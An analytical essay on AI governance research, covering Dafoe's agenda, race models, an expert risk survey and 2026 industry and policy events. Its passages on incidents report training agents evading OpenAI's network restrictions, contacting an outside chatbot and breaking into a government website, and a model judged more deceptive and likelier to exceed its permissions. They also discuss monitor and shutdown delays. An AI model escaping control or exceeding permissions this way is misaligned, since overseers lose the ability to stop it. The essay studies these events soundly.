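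The US government recommends a similar mixture. On 16 October, NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order tells agencies to write instead of "AI", regardless of a system's ability.) The agencies advise developers to limit what AI agents can access, hire independent auditors, restart work only when senior leaders accept the risk, and report near-misses. Aviation safety depends heavily on near-miss reports, but a company may hesitate to volunteer them if its competitors don't.

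### Is there evidence that the rules work?

In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues found important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use. Models change so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions. More evidence has appeared since then, mostly from one company's accounts of its own conduct.

The best evidence in favour is that the rules have sometimes stopped work the company wanted to do. OpenAI paused training in August, and in September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which the company's head of safety systems says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its permissions. Internal tests had found this before any customer used the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the decision was part of the normal course of business,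 since the model would not have been good for users. If so, the decision is weaker evidence of what the company would do with a model that was unsafe but very profitable.

An incident on 20 September is a more direct test, because the new monitoring rules were already in place. An agent in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. If the alert was in the most serious category, the run continued about five times as long as the 30-minute rule allowed. The monitoring worked much better than it had in July, when nobody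 connected the agents' activity to the Hugging Face breach for more than a week, but the ability to stop a run matters more, and that failed.

OpenAI responded with another pause and faster controls. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that training work now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The company can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. When staff have to give that order, the delay before they give it matters much more than the 35 seconds. If an alert took 15 minutes to arrive and staff used the full 30 minutes to investigate it, an agent could act for over 45 minutes before anyone stopped it, even if everything worked. Cutting the 35 seconds to one second would make almost no difference, whereas a rule to pause first and investigate afterwards would remove most of the delay. That rule would also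 interrupt a lot of harmless work, because every false alarm would trigger a pause.

The number of reported incidents is a poor measure of progress. Tom's Hardware cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including failed attempts and many that did no real harm. Better monitoring finds more incidents, so the count could rise even as models become safer. Companies can also be slow to disclose incidents. OpenAI took 84 days to tell an Australian government agency that its agents had broken into one of the agency's websites.

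In September OpenAI introduced a system for publishing misalignment reports more regularly. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* says that any employee can flag a case, but technical staff decide whether to publish it. The company warned that the first six reports did not show how often such behaviour occurs. To measure that rate, researchers would need every company to count incidents per hour of agent activity, using the same monitor and the same definition of an incident. No developer has published a count that outsiders could use to compare companies.

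Rules also depend on the people who apply them. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in October, argues that specific rules and new laws aren't enough and that AI companies need a different culture (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). The events of May support him to some extent, since staff noticed the problem and the organisation didn't respond. But culture is hard to inspect, and a regulator can't order a company to have a good one. It would be more practical to require protected channels for raising concerns, deadlines for answering them and records of who overruled whom, all of which an auditor could check.

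### Research groups that do both

Several research bodies now combine the two kinds of expertise. Reuel leads the Technical AI Governance Research Lab at Harvard's Belfer Center with Stephen Casper, who also co-wrote *Open Problems*. Casper is a computer scientist who teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School, a school of public policy. According to the Belfer Center's *Technical AI Governance Research*, the lab evaluates AI systems, studies their effects on society and examines which governance measures work and why. Feakins, Habli and Morgan's work on safety cases also brings together York's centre for safe AI systems and its law school.

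The Belfer lab's AI Observatory measures how people use AI. It collected 85,633 conversational turns, with the users' consent, from seven datasets covering different AI systems. Company reports on AI use tend to emphasise work. The researchers found that Anthropic's method would have filtered out 48% of the conversations in their data. A government that relied on company figures could badly underestimate how many people bring personal problems to a chatbot, and might write its rules mainly for workplace use.

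## What does research on governing extreme AI risks ask?

Dafoe sorts the questions in his agenda into three clusters: the technical landscape, AI politics and ideal governance. He compares the task to building a new city. Studying the technical landscape is like learning about the materials, such as how strong steel is and whether its price is falling. AI politics is like understanding the developers, residents and businesses, who want different things and can easily make one another worse off. Ideal governance is like working out what a good city would look like and drawing up plans that most people could accept.

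Most real problems involve all three. To design a limit on the training of very large models, for example, researchers would need to know whether outsiders could detect the training, which governments and companies would accept the limit, and what it should still allow.

Dafoe's slides from a 2019 talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), add policy as a fourth part of the scheme, meaning the translation of long-term goals into concrete near-term actions. The addition was useful because the 2018 agenda focuses far more on what researchers should find out than on what officials should do with the answers.

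### Will progress be sudden?

The technical landscape covers what AI could do, when, and in what order. Dafoe first asks whether AI might improve suddenly across many tasks at once. If it did, most transformative capabilities would arrive together, and research on their likely order would be wasted. The answer also affects the other clusters. For example, he thinks most questions about domestic politics matter less if AGI is under ten years away.

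He lists several ways in which sudden progress could happen. Many tasks might depend on one shared ability, so that a single advance unlocks them all. Deep learning had already done this on a smaller scale for image recognition, translation and game playing. Progress might also be waiting for one missing input. Dafoe illustrates this with a function in which the scarcest input sets the limit:

progress = min(algorithms, computing power, data)

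If algorithms are at level 1 and the other two inputs are at level 10, progress is 1, and a breakthrough that raised algorithms to 10 would increase it tenfold. The unused computing power and data are called an overhang. If computing power had been at 2, the same breakthrough would only have doubled progress. In practice, inputs can partly replace one another, so the function exaggerates the effect, but it shows why researchers want to measure underused inputs.

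A capability could also spread suddenly even if it took years to develop. Training a model often takes far more computing power than running it. If a developer trained a model on 10,000 chips and running each copy took ten, the same chips could run 1,000 copies the day after training ended.

The most discussed possibility is that AI speeds up AI research. Let *r* be the ratio of each generation's improvement to the previous generation's improvement. If *r* stays at 0.8, the improvements shrink, and all future generations together add less than five times the first improvement. If *r* stays at 1.2, ten generations add about 26 times the first improvement, and the total keeps growing faster. Dafoe's condition for an "intelligence explosion" is essentially that *r* stays above 1.

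Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom argued that rapid, general progress was plausible. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano were among the sceptics. Dafoe notes that history supports the sceptics, since technology tends to advance gradually, unevenly and in many places at once.

By late 2026, the evidence pointed to fast but uneven progress. Carollo and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in algorithms' efficiency, which amounts to a doubling about every seven and a half months, yet AI agents' papers failed Narayanan and Kapoor's tests of open-ended research. Dafoe's sceptics would expect this gap, and it counts against the view that all the important abilities would arrive together.

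It reveals much less about *r*. AI coding tools were speeding up research, but that doesn't show whether each generation helps the next by more than it was helped itself. An average of threefold a year could also hide long pauses and sudden jumps. A sudden takeoff therefore remained possible, but people who expected one had to rely more on a feedback loop that might strengthen later than on a single breakthrough.

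### Can anyone forecast it?

The simplest method is to find a steady trend and extend it. Dafoe cites Amodei and Hernandez's finding that the computing power used to train leading systems had been doubling every 3.5 months. He also cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar could buy was doubling only every three to five years. Most of the growth must therefore have come from increased spending.

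Extrapolating such a trend can be badly misleading. For it to continue, spending on the largest training runs would have had to double about every 3.9 months, even if hardware improved at the faster of those rates. If a run cost $1 million in 2018, its 2026 equivalent would have cost about $28 trillion, roughly a year's output of the US economy. The trend had to slow down, but the past data alone could not show when. Dafoe says that extrapolation requires the causes of the trend to persist and the input to have a known relation to the outcome that matters. Computing power is easy to count, but using it to forecast surveillance or cyberattacks also requires knowing how it affects them.

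He would prefer rival theories that make many comparable predictions, so that researchers can find out which does best. According to an appendix to the agenda, a good target for such predictions should be relevant, unambiguous and uncertain in the near term, and success at predicting it should indicate skill at longer forecasts. The targets should also cover different routes to the same outcome.

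The target should also be a reliable sign of the event people care about. If *E* is that event and *Y* is reaching the target, then P(*Y* | *E*) and P(not *Y* | not *E*) should both be close to 1. Suppose forecasters give a 5% chance that AI is about to become able to run a company's cyber defences unaided, and that a system with this ability would pass a certain test 95% of the time. If systems without the ability passed only 1% of the time, a pass would raise the chance to 83%. If developers had learned to train for the test, and 20% of systems without the ability passed, a pass would raise the chance to only 20%.

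Since 2018, researchers have made much more progress on measurement than on prediction, and they now have many more tests of specific abilities. In August 2026, OpenAI could say only that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold. Korinek and colleagues' economic scenarios come closer to what Dafoe wanted because they give figures for 2030 that anyone can check. But the scenarios have no probabilities, so nobody can score them as forecasts. Long-range dates still depend heavily on wording, as the 69-year gap between experts' dates for two descriptions of full automation showed.

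### What will people and governments do?

The second cluster, AI politics, covers who the relevant actors are, what they want and what they can do, according to *Governing the AI Revolution*, an announcement by the Stanford security centre CISAC of a talk by Dafoe. Much of AI politics concerns races between companies or states and the agreements that might restrain them, but Dafoe also asks about the public and about governments' control of research.

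One of Dafoe's questions is what could produce an AI "Sputnik moment". When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies already knew about Soviet progress, and the Eisenhower administration tried but failed to persuade the public that the launch didn't matter much. Within months the government had reorganised its technology policy and created the agency now called DARPA. Dafoe concludes that public opinion can move policy against the wishes of the people in charge.

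He suggests surveying people about imagined events and studying groups that have experienced a change early. The agenda cites three studies of the second kind, all about automation. One study used survey data from 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012 and found that people whose jobs were easier to automate were more likely to support redistribution. This is a correlation, and the machines that automated work before 2012 were mostly much less capable than today's, but it is better evidence than people's guesses about how they would feel.

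Zhang and Dafoe's 2019 survey recorded what Americans thought about AI, but it couldn't show what would change their minds. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 was a possible test of that. US agencies responded three months later by publishing practices that were only voluntary, which suggests the intrusion did not prompt action on the scale that Sputnik did.

Dafoe also asks when a state would take control of AI research, close it to outsiders or treat it as a matter of national security. Historians could study earlier attempts to close off a technology, and lawyers could establish which powers governments already have. In 2018 researchers published most basic AI research openly. Companies have since closed much of the most advanced work, a possibility Dafoe allows for but does not emphasise. Two of the three agencies behind the 2026 practices deal with security, so governments have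 begun to move towards treating AI as a security matter. They are still far from taking control of the research, and there is no good answer yet to Dafoe's question about what would lead them to do so.

### What should they aim for?

Ideal governance concerns what people would build if they could cooperate well enough. Dafoe asks what different groups want from AI, which institutions could resist both a would-be dictator and an oppressive majority, and how to describe the benefits of cooperation so that rivals want them. Ethics, psychology and surveys across cultures could help identify what groups want. For the question about institutions, he wants the field to recruit political scientists instead of trying to work out good government from scratch.

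He argues for starting early because institutions are easier to shape while the stakes are fairly low, and because a powerful state may cooperate more readily now if it sees that the long-term plan respects its interests.

Dafoe called this the least developed cluster, both in his agenda and among researchers. It still lagged behind the other clusters in 2026. Comparisons such as Wa Nkongolo's show that governments have different priorities for AI, but identifying those differences is only a first step towards an arrangement they could all accept. Progress is slow partly because nobody can determine by measurement how much freedom to give up for security.

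### Choosing a question

Because there are so many questions, Dafoe advises researchers to choose ones that are important, tractable and neglected, and that suit their own skills and interests. A question is more likely to be important if it could change how people understand the problem as a whole or inform an urgent decision. It is more tractable if someone can describe a clear method for answering it, study it in isolation or reduce it to facts. It is more likely to be neglected if the answer doesn't directly add to anyone's profit or power, or if no established discipline covers it.

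The question of how much AI improves when developers use more computing power is important because forecasts and limits on training both depend on the answer. It is also tractable, since engineers can train models of different sizes and compare them. But it is not very neglected, because companies stand to profit from the answer and study it heavily. That assessment would change if companies kept their results private, because officials can't use results they never see. Independent work might then be valuable even if it repeated what companies already knew.

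The question of what event would turn public opinion is important if a frightened public might demand hasty laws. It is less tractable than the first question because there are few past cases and people predict their own reactions poorly. It is also fairly neglected, since parties and companies pay mostly for polls about their own candidates and products. A political scientist should probably choose this question, and an engineer with access to many chips should choose the first.

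Dafoe gives no weights for combining the criteria. His simplest advice is to start with whatever question interests you most. This is sensible for individuals, who do better work on subjects they enjoy, but a funder can't use it to divide a budget.

### Later agendas

Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), catalogue about 400 questions in their 2025 agenda. They arrange them by four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI:

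- The world builds an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work, and eventually uses it.
- The US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide.
- Governments continue to regulate companies lightly.
- Rival states hold back one another's projects by threatening sabotage.

For each scenario, they ask what would make it workable, how it might fail and how to move to something safer. This raises questions that are easy to miss in Dafoe's arrangement, such as how a national AI project would recognise that its own strategy had become too dangerous. They also ask what companies and governments should do in an AI emergency, which the 2026 incidents made much less hypothetical.

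They label some questions as best suited to government staff or to AI developers, which is more practical than a single long list. They also star the questions they think are especially important. The starred questions and their sub-questions make up about 40% of the projects, so a reader who considers only those still has around 160 to choose from.

Barnett and Scher have no chapter on jobs or inequality, and they mostly defer the question of what should happen after a halt. They barely cover ideal governance, which was already the thinnest cluster in Dafoe's agenda. They chose these priorities because they think the current path will probably end in human extinction. They state this view openly and say the agenda reflects their team's opinions rather than those of MIRI as a whole.

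Their view also affects how they compare the scenarios. They rate the halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and every other scenario as high-risk on at least one measure. But these ratings mostly describe each scenario as defined, and the halt is defined as one that works. They list "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the halt but leave it out of the risk ratings. A government choosing what to attempt would also need to know how likely the attempt was to fail, and what would happen if it did.

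Safety risks are the whole purpose of Barnett and Scher's agenda, but they are only one of nine headings in the economists' agenda by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Growth, innovation, the flow of information and human well-being also have their own headings. Korinek's summary of an earlier version, NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, lists eight areas of research. The later version adds "transition dynamics", meaning how the economy gets from its present state to a transformed one. The transition matters because a change that eventually makes everyone richer could still leave people without work for ten years.

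The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* follows Dafoe more closely. It separates research on the technology itself from research on the conditions in which people develop and deploy it, and it treats alignment as one of the technical matters that governance researchers need to understand.

Funding gives some idea of whose concerns shape each agenda. The annual report of GovAI (2018), Dafoe's research centre, lists Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute among its funders. Open Philanthropy had made risks from advanced AI a priority two years earlier, so it isn't surprising that Dafoe wrote for readers already concerned about extreme stakes. A grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation supported the economists' 2025 workshop, according to NBER's *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop, Fall 2025* (2025). Korinek was also the lead author of the 2026 scenarios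 from an institute at Anthropic, which sells the technology he was modelling. These ties are a better guide to what research may be missing than to whether its results are wrong. A developer's institute, for example, has less reason than MIRI to study how a government could shut developers down.

### What 272 experts think is most dangerous

Researchers who want to prioritize the most important risks have to decide which those are. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

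The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over five years, but rated severity only for those they knew about. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, each dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks, and then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

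A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. Without additional measures, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows some of the highest averages.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without additional measures | With pragmatic measures |
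|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Five risks stayed above 10% with pragmatic measures: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), concentration of power (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 risks stayed at or above 5%.

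These figures don't describe the extreme risks in Dafoe's agenda. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's annual output, and humanity would recover from it. The definition's thresholds for money and deaths also differ greatly in severity. US agencies often value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, which would make $100 billion equivalent to about 10,000 deaths, rather than the definition's million. An expert thinking about money would therefore call an event catastrophic at a much lower level of harm than one thinking about deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across types of harm. They note that forecasting tournaments, which set the threshold for catastrophe at 800 million deaths, produced probability estimates of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

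The averages also hide sharp disagreement among the experts about the chance of the worst outcomes. If nine experts gave a risk a 2% chance of catastrophe and one gave it 90%, the average would be 10.8%, even though none of them gave that estimate. Some averages are also imprecise because few experts rated those risks. False or misleading information averaged 12.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 18.1%, so its rank among the 18 risks is uncertain.

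The risks also can't be added together, because they overlap heavily. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but if the same event would trigger all the catastrophes, the chance would be only about as high as the largest single figure, 21.5%. The survey didn't include a question about the combined chance.

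The choice of experts probably pushed the estimates up. Some volunteered for the study, and people worried about AI are more likely to do so. The experts also rated the risks they specialised in, which they may take more seriously than other people do. The paper cites research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the paper, did not influence the data or analysis.

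The survey's comparisons between risks are more trustworthy than the percentages themselves, because general pessimism would affect every risk. The experts thought pragmatic measures would help with all 24 risks. Some of the larger reductions may reflect higher starting estimates, but that doesn't explain why competition, which started almost five points below dangerous capabilities, fell by about as much. The experts may have thought competition was easier to reduce. They may also have had different measures in mind, since the survey didn't say what "pragmatic" efforts would include.

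They agreed more about who would suffer and who should act. They judged users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable, and assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI, governments and standards bodies. This supports Dafoe's description of AI risks as externalities, at least as a summary of informed opinion. It also helps explain why voluntary caution might fall short.

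By Dafoe's criteria, the survey provides evidence about importance but almost none about tractability, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost. A risk with a 12% chance of catastrophe that nobody knows how to reduce might deserve less money than one with a 7% chance and a cheap remedy. The first risk might also call for a different response, such as not deploying the system at all.

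## What would stop competition from undermining safety?

The experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey thought pragmatic measures could greatly reduce the danger from competition between AI developers or states. Formal models of technology races can help identify such measures by showing which features of a race make competitors less careful. Events in 2026 showed how some possible remedies work in practice.

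### Why careful teams cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

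A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Everyone gets 0 after a disaster. The teams don't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but when it is 1, each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them have chosen the same *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens 1/*n* of the time. The gain and the loss balance when:

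*s* × *e* / µ = 1 / *n*

So each team chooses *s* = µ / (*e* × *n*), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Both teams would prefer a race with complete safety, because each would then have a 50% chance of winning with an AI that works, compared with 25% in equilibrium. But neither can rely on the other to stay careful, because a team that cut its safety slightly below 1 would gain twice as much from its better chance of winning as it lost from the higher risk of disaster.

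The paper also covers races in which each team knows only its own capability, and races in which all teams know every team's capability. The table shows the chance of disaster that the formulas give when µ is 1.

| | No team knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
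| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, the one exception being that they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With enmity at 0.5 and µ, the importance of capability relative to cutting corners, at 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

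Surprisingly, teams are more careful when they don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects to reduce hostility, but sharing also reveals capabilities. They acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

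The percentages are not estimates for real AI companies. In the model, the teams race only once, every failure is a total disaster, and no regulator can punish anyone. The model is useful because it shows that people who all fear a disaster can still make one likely, even when none of them is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

### Is a close race more dangerous?

When every team knows everyone's capabilities, the leader only has to be fast enough to deter the second-place team. If its lead in capability is Δ, it can maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, where *e* is the teams' enmity. At an enmity of 1, the safety level equals the lead, so a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.1.

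Dafoe considers the idea that races are more dangerous when the leader's margin is small plausible and important, but asks whether it is true in general. If close races are the most dangerous, he says, leading developers should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading to others, which would mean less open research.

He points to a different result in Hörner (2004), *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, which models two firms that keep trying to innovate and finds that competition is generally not fiercest when they are closest. A firm invests when it is far enough ahead to secure a lasting lead, or when it is behind and wants to catch up. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, find that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

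These economists model how hard firms work, while Armstrong and colleagues model how careful they are. A firm can work harder, for instance by hiring more engineers, without skipping any tests. Hörner's result therefore doesn't refute the claim about small leads, but it does show that a large lead may not slow a race, because a leader might speed up if it thinks it can make victory certain.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* suggests that the size of a lead matters less than whether the follower can overtake. In its model, a follower gives up if the leader is sure to stay ahead, even when the gap is small, but keeps competing if it has some chance of jumping into first place. In AI, a new algorithm or theft could produce such a jump. Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe in 2018 and now argues for slowing AI down, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is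 stealing models from American companies. If so, an apparent one-year lead might give an American company hardly any extra time for safety work. Better security could then do as much as faster research to let the company be cautious.

### Would cheaper safety solve the problem?

The formula for the simplest race can also include how much precautions slow a team. If complete safety slows a team by *k* instead of 1, the score becomes *c* − *k* × *s*, and the equilibrium becomes *s* = µ / (*k* × *e* × *n*). In the race between two hostile teams, lowering *k* from 1 to 0.8 reduces the chance of disaster from 50% to 37.5%, and lowering it to 0.5 removes the risk.

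This is probably too optimistic, because the teams in the formula can't use the savings for anything else. A real developer also decides how powerful a system to build. Suppose that a company is willing to build a system with a 10% chance of a serious accident, and that researchers then find a technique that halves the risk of any system. If the company builds the same system, the risk falls to 5%. But the company might use the technique to build a more powerful system that would otherwise have had a 16% risk. The risk is then 8%, so the choice of a more powerful system has cancelled more than half of the improvement. If the company chose a system that would otherwise have had a 24% risk, the risk would be 12%, which is higher than it was before the technique was found.

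Research on the safety production function would show how much safety developers get for a given investment, but governments also need to know what developers will do with the savings if safety becomes cheaper. A rule that limited risk, instead of requiring a particular technique, would prevent companies from cancelling out the safety gain by taking more risk. But someone would have to measure the risk, which is much harder than checking whether a company used the technique.

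### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under its revised safety policy of February 2026, it would no longer pause unless it was significantly ahead of its competitors. This is understandable for a company that expects less careful rivals to overtake it, but it means the company has no commitment to pause when competition is closest.

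In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. They asked the US government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their position is close to how the teams behave in the race model, because they wanted everyone to go more slowly but didn't expect any company to do so alone.

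Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the same case in September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, he proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as their own employees, that developers adopt shared safety standards, and that countries coordinate how fast AI advances. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would accept such evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay.

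Within a week, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies. Huamani reports that they claim the public exchange amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, which would leave customers with less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government to mediate such discussions between companies, or at least enable them. Whatever the merits of the lawsuit, companies can't easily escape a race by agreement, because competition law exists to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less and makes no obvious exception for those who say they are doing it for safety.

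The companies kept releasing products. International Business Times reports that in early October, Anthropic released a small model that cost about 75% less to run than its predecessor, while OpenAI and Google launched new services. These releases are only weak evidence that the companies were insincere, because a cheaper small model does little to advance the most powerful systems.

On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities, give an internal team the power to verify safety, hire an external auditor and put a board committee in charge of the process. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* criticises the 308-word text for setting no deadlines or penalties, and says every signatory already had similar arrangements. In the race model, the accord left the payoffs almost unchanged, because a company that cut corners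 on safety would lose only some reputation. The accord's most useful line may be the one that allows for turning the measures into law later.

Two months later the companies asked for more. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) describes a second essay by Amodei, published on 30 November, in which he calls for mandatory risk assessments and audits, and for government power to block a model's training or release. He also suggests a 60-to-90-day pause before a company can use a new model to develop the next one. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards worked before crossing each limit.

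The effect of Amodei's pause would depend on how fast the companies were moving. If each generation of models takes 120 days to build, the pause would lengthen the cycle to 180 to 210 days, so a company would complete three or four generations in two years instead of six. If AI researchers' tools shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same pause would make it three to four times as long. A fixed pause therefore slows progress most when progress is fastest, which is when people would have the least time to check each model.

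Anthropic also acted on its own. According to Axios, Amodei wrote that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. The delay is better evidence of sincerity than an essay because it costs money, and it shows that competition doesn't rule out all restraint. But six weeks is a small concession for a leading company, and many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly thought that their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely.

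### Could Congress make the rules binding?

A law can solve the companies' problem because it also slows their rivals. In September, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that senators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

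Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily halt work on some advanced models, and punish some reckless violations with up to 20 years in prison. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill also calls for international agreements to stop others from building superintelligence abroad. Without such agreements, the ban would apply to only one of the countries competing to build it.

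The Democrats' victory in the November elections improved the chances of some legislation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House of Representatives. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

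Public opinion favours action, with 64% of Americans saying in a September poll by AP and NORC that AI was developing too fast. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed on what to include in a final bill, or on whether federal rules should replace state rules. Lau and colleagues describe one attempt to regulate the most dangerous part of the race. Representative Lori Trahan was revising a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, but her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

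Wiblin thinks Congress can still do a good deal despite the veto. It can question company staff under oath, or attach AI measures to bills a president is reluctant to block, such as the annual defence bill. But he doubts this would slow the race enough. He guesses that it would take another incident at least as shocking as the intrusion at Hugging Face to change Trump's mind or produce majorities large enough to override him. So he wants people to draft good legislation in advance, because Congress would otherwise write it in anger within a few weeks.

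### Six conditions for agreement between states

An American law would not bind China. Dafoe offers six conjectures about when rival states are most likely to cooperate on transformative AI. The table compares his 2018 views with the situation in late 2026. The evidence for the judgements in the last column follows.

| Condition | Dafoe in 2018 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides see a strong interest in agreeing | Could be good, if both came to fear a catastrophe | Mixed |
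| They trust each other | Fairly good, by the standards of arms races | Worse |
| They agree on what compliance would mean | Poor | Poor, with one narrow exception |
| Others can check compliance easily, publicly and quickly | Poor, though technology might help | Still poor |
| Being cheated would do a state little harm | Poor, though technology might help | Worse |
| There is otherwise little to gain by cheating | Poor | Probably worse |

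In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. They did not agree on a name for the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese government calling it an "AI Dialogue". On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

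Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The agreement is the narrow exception in the table. It addresses the real danger of a war that escalates faster than people can control, but it doesn't limit how quickly either country develops AI. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because an inspector couldn't easily tell whether an officer had considered a computer's recommendation or approved it without thinking.

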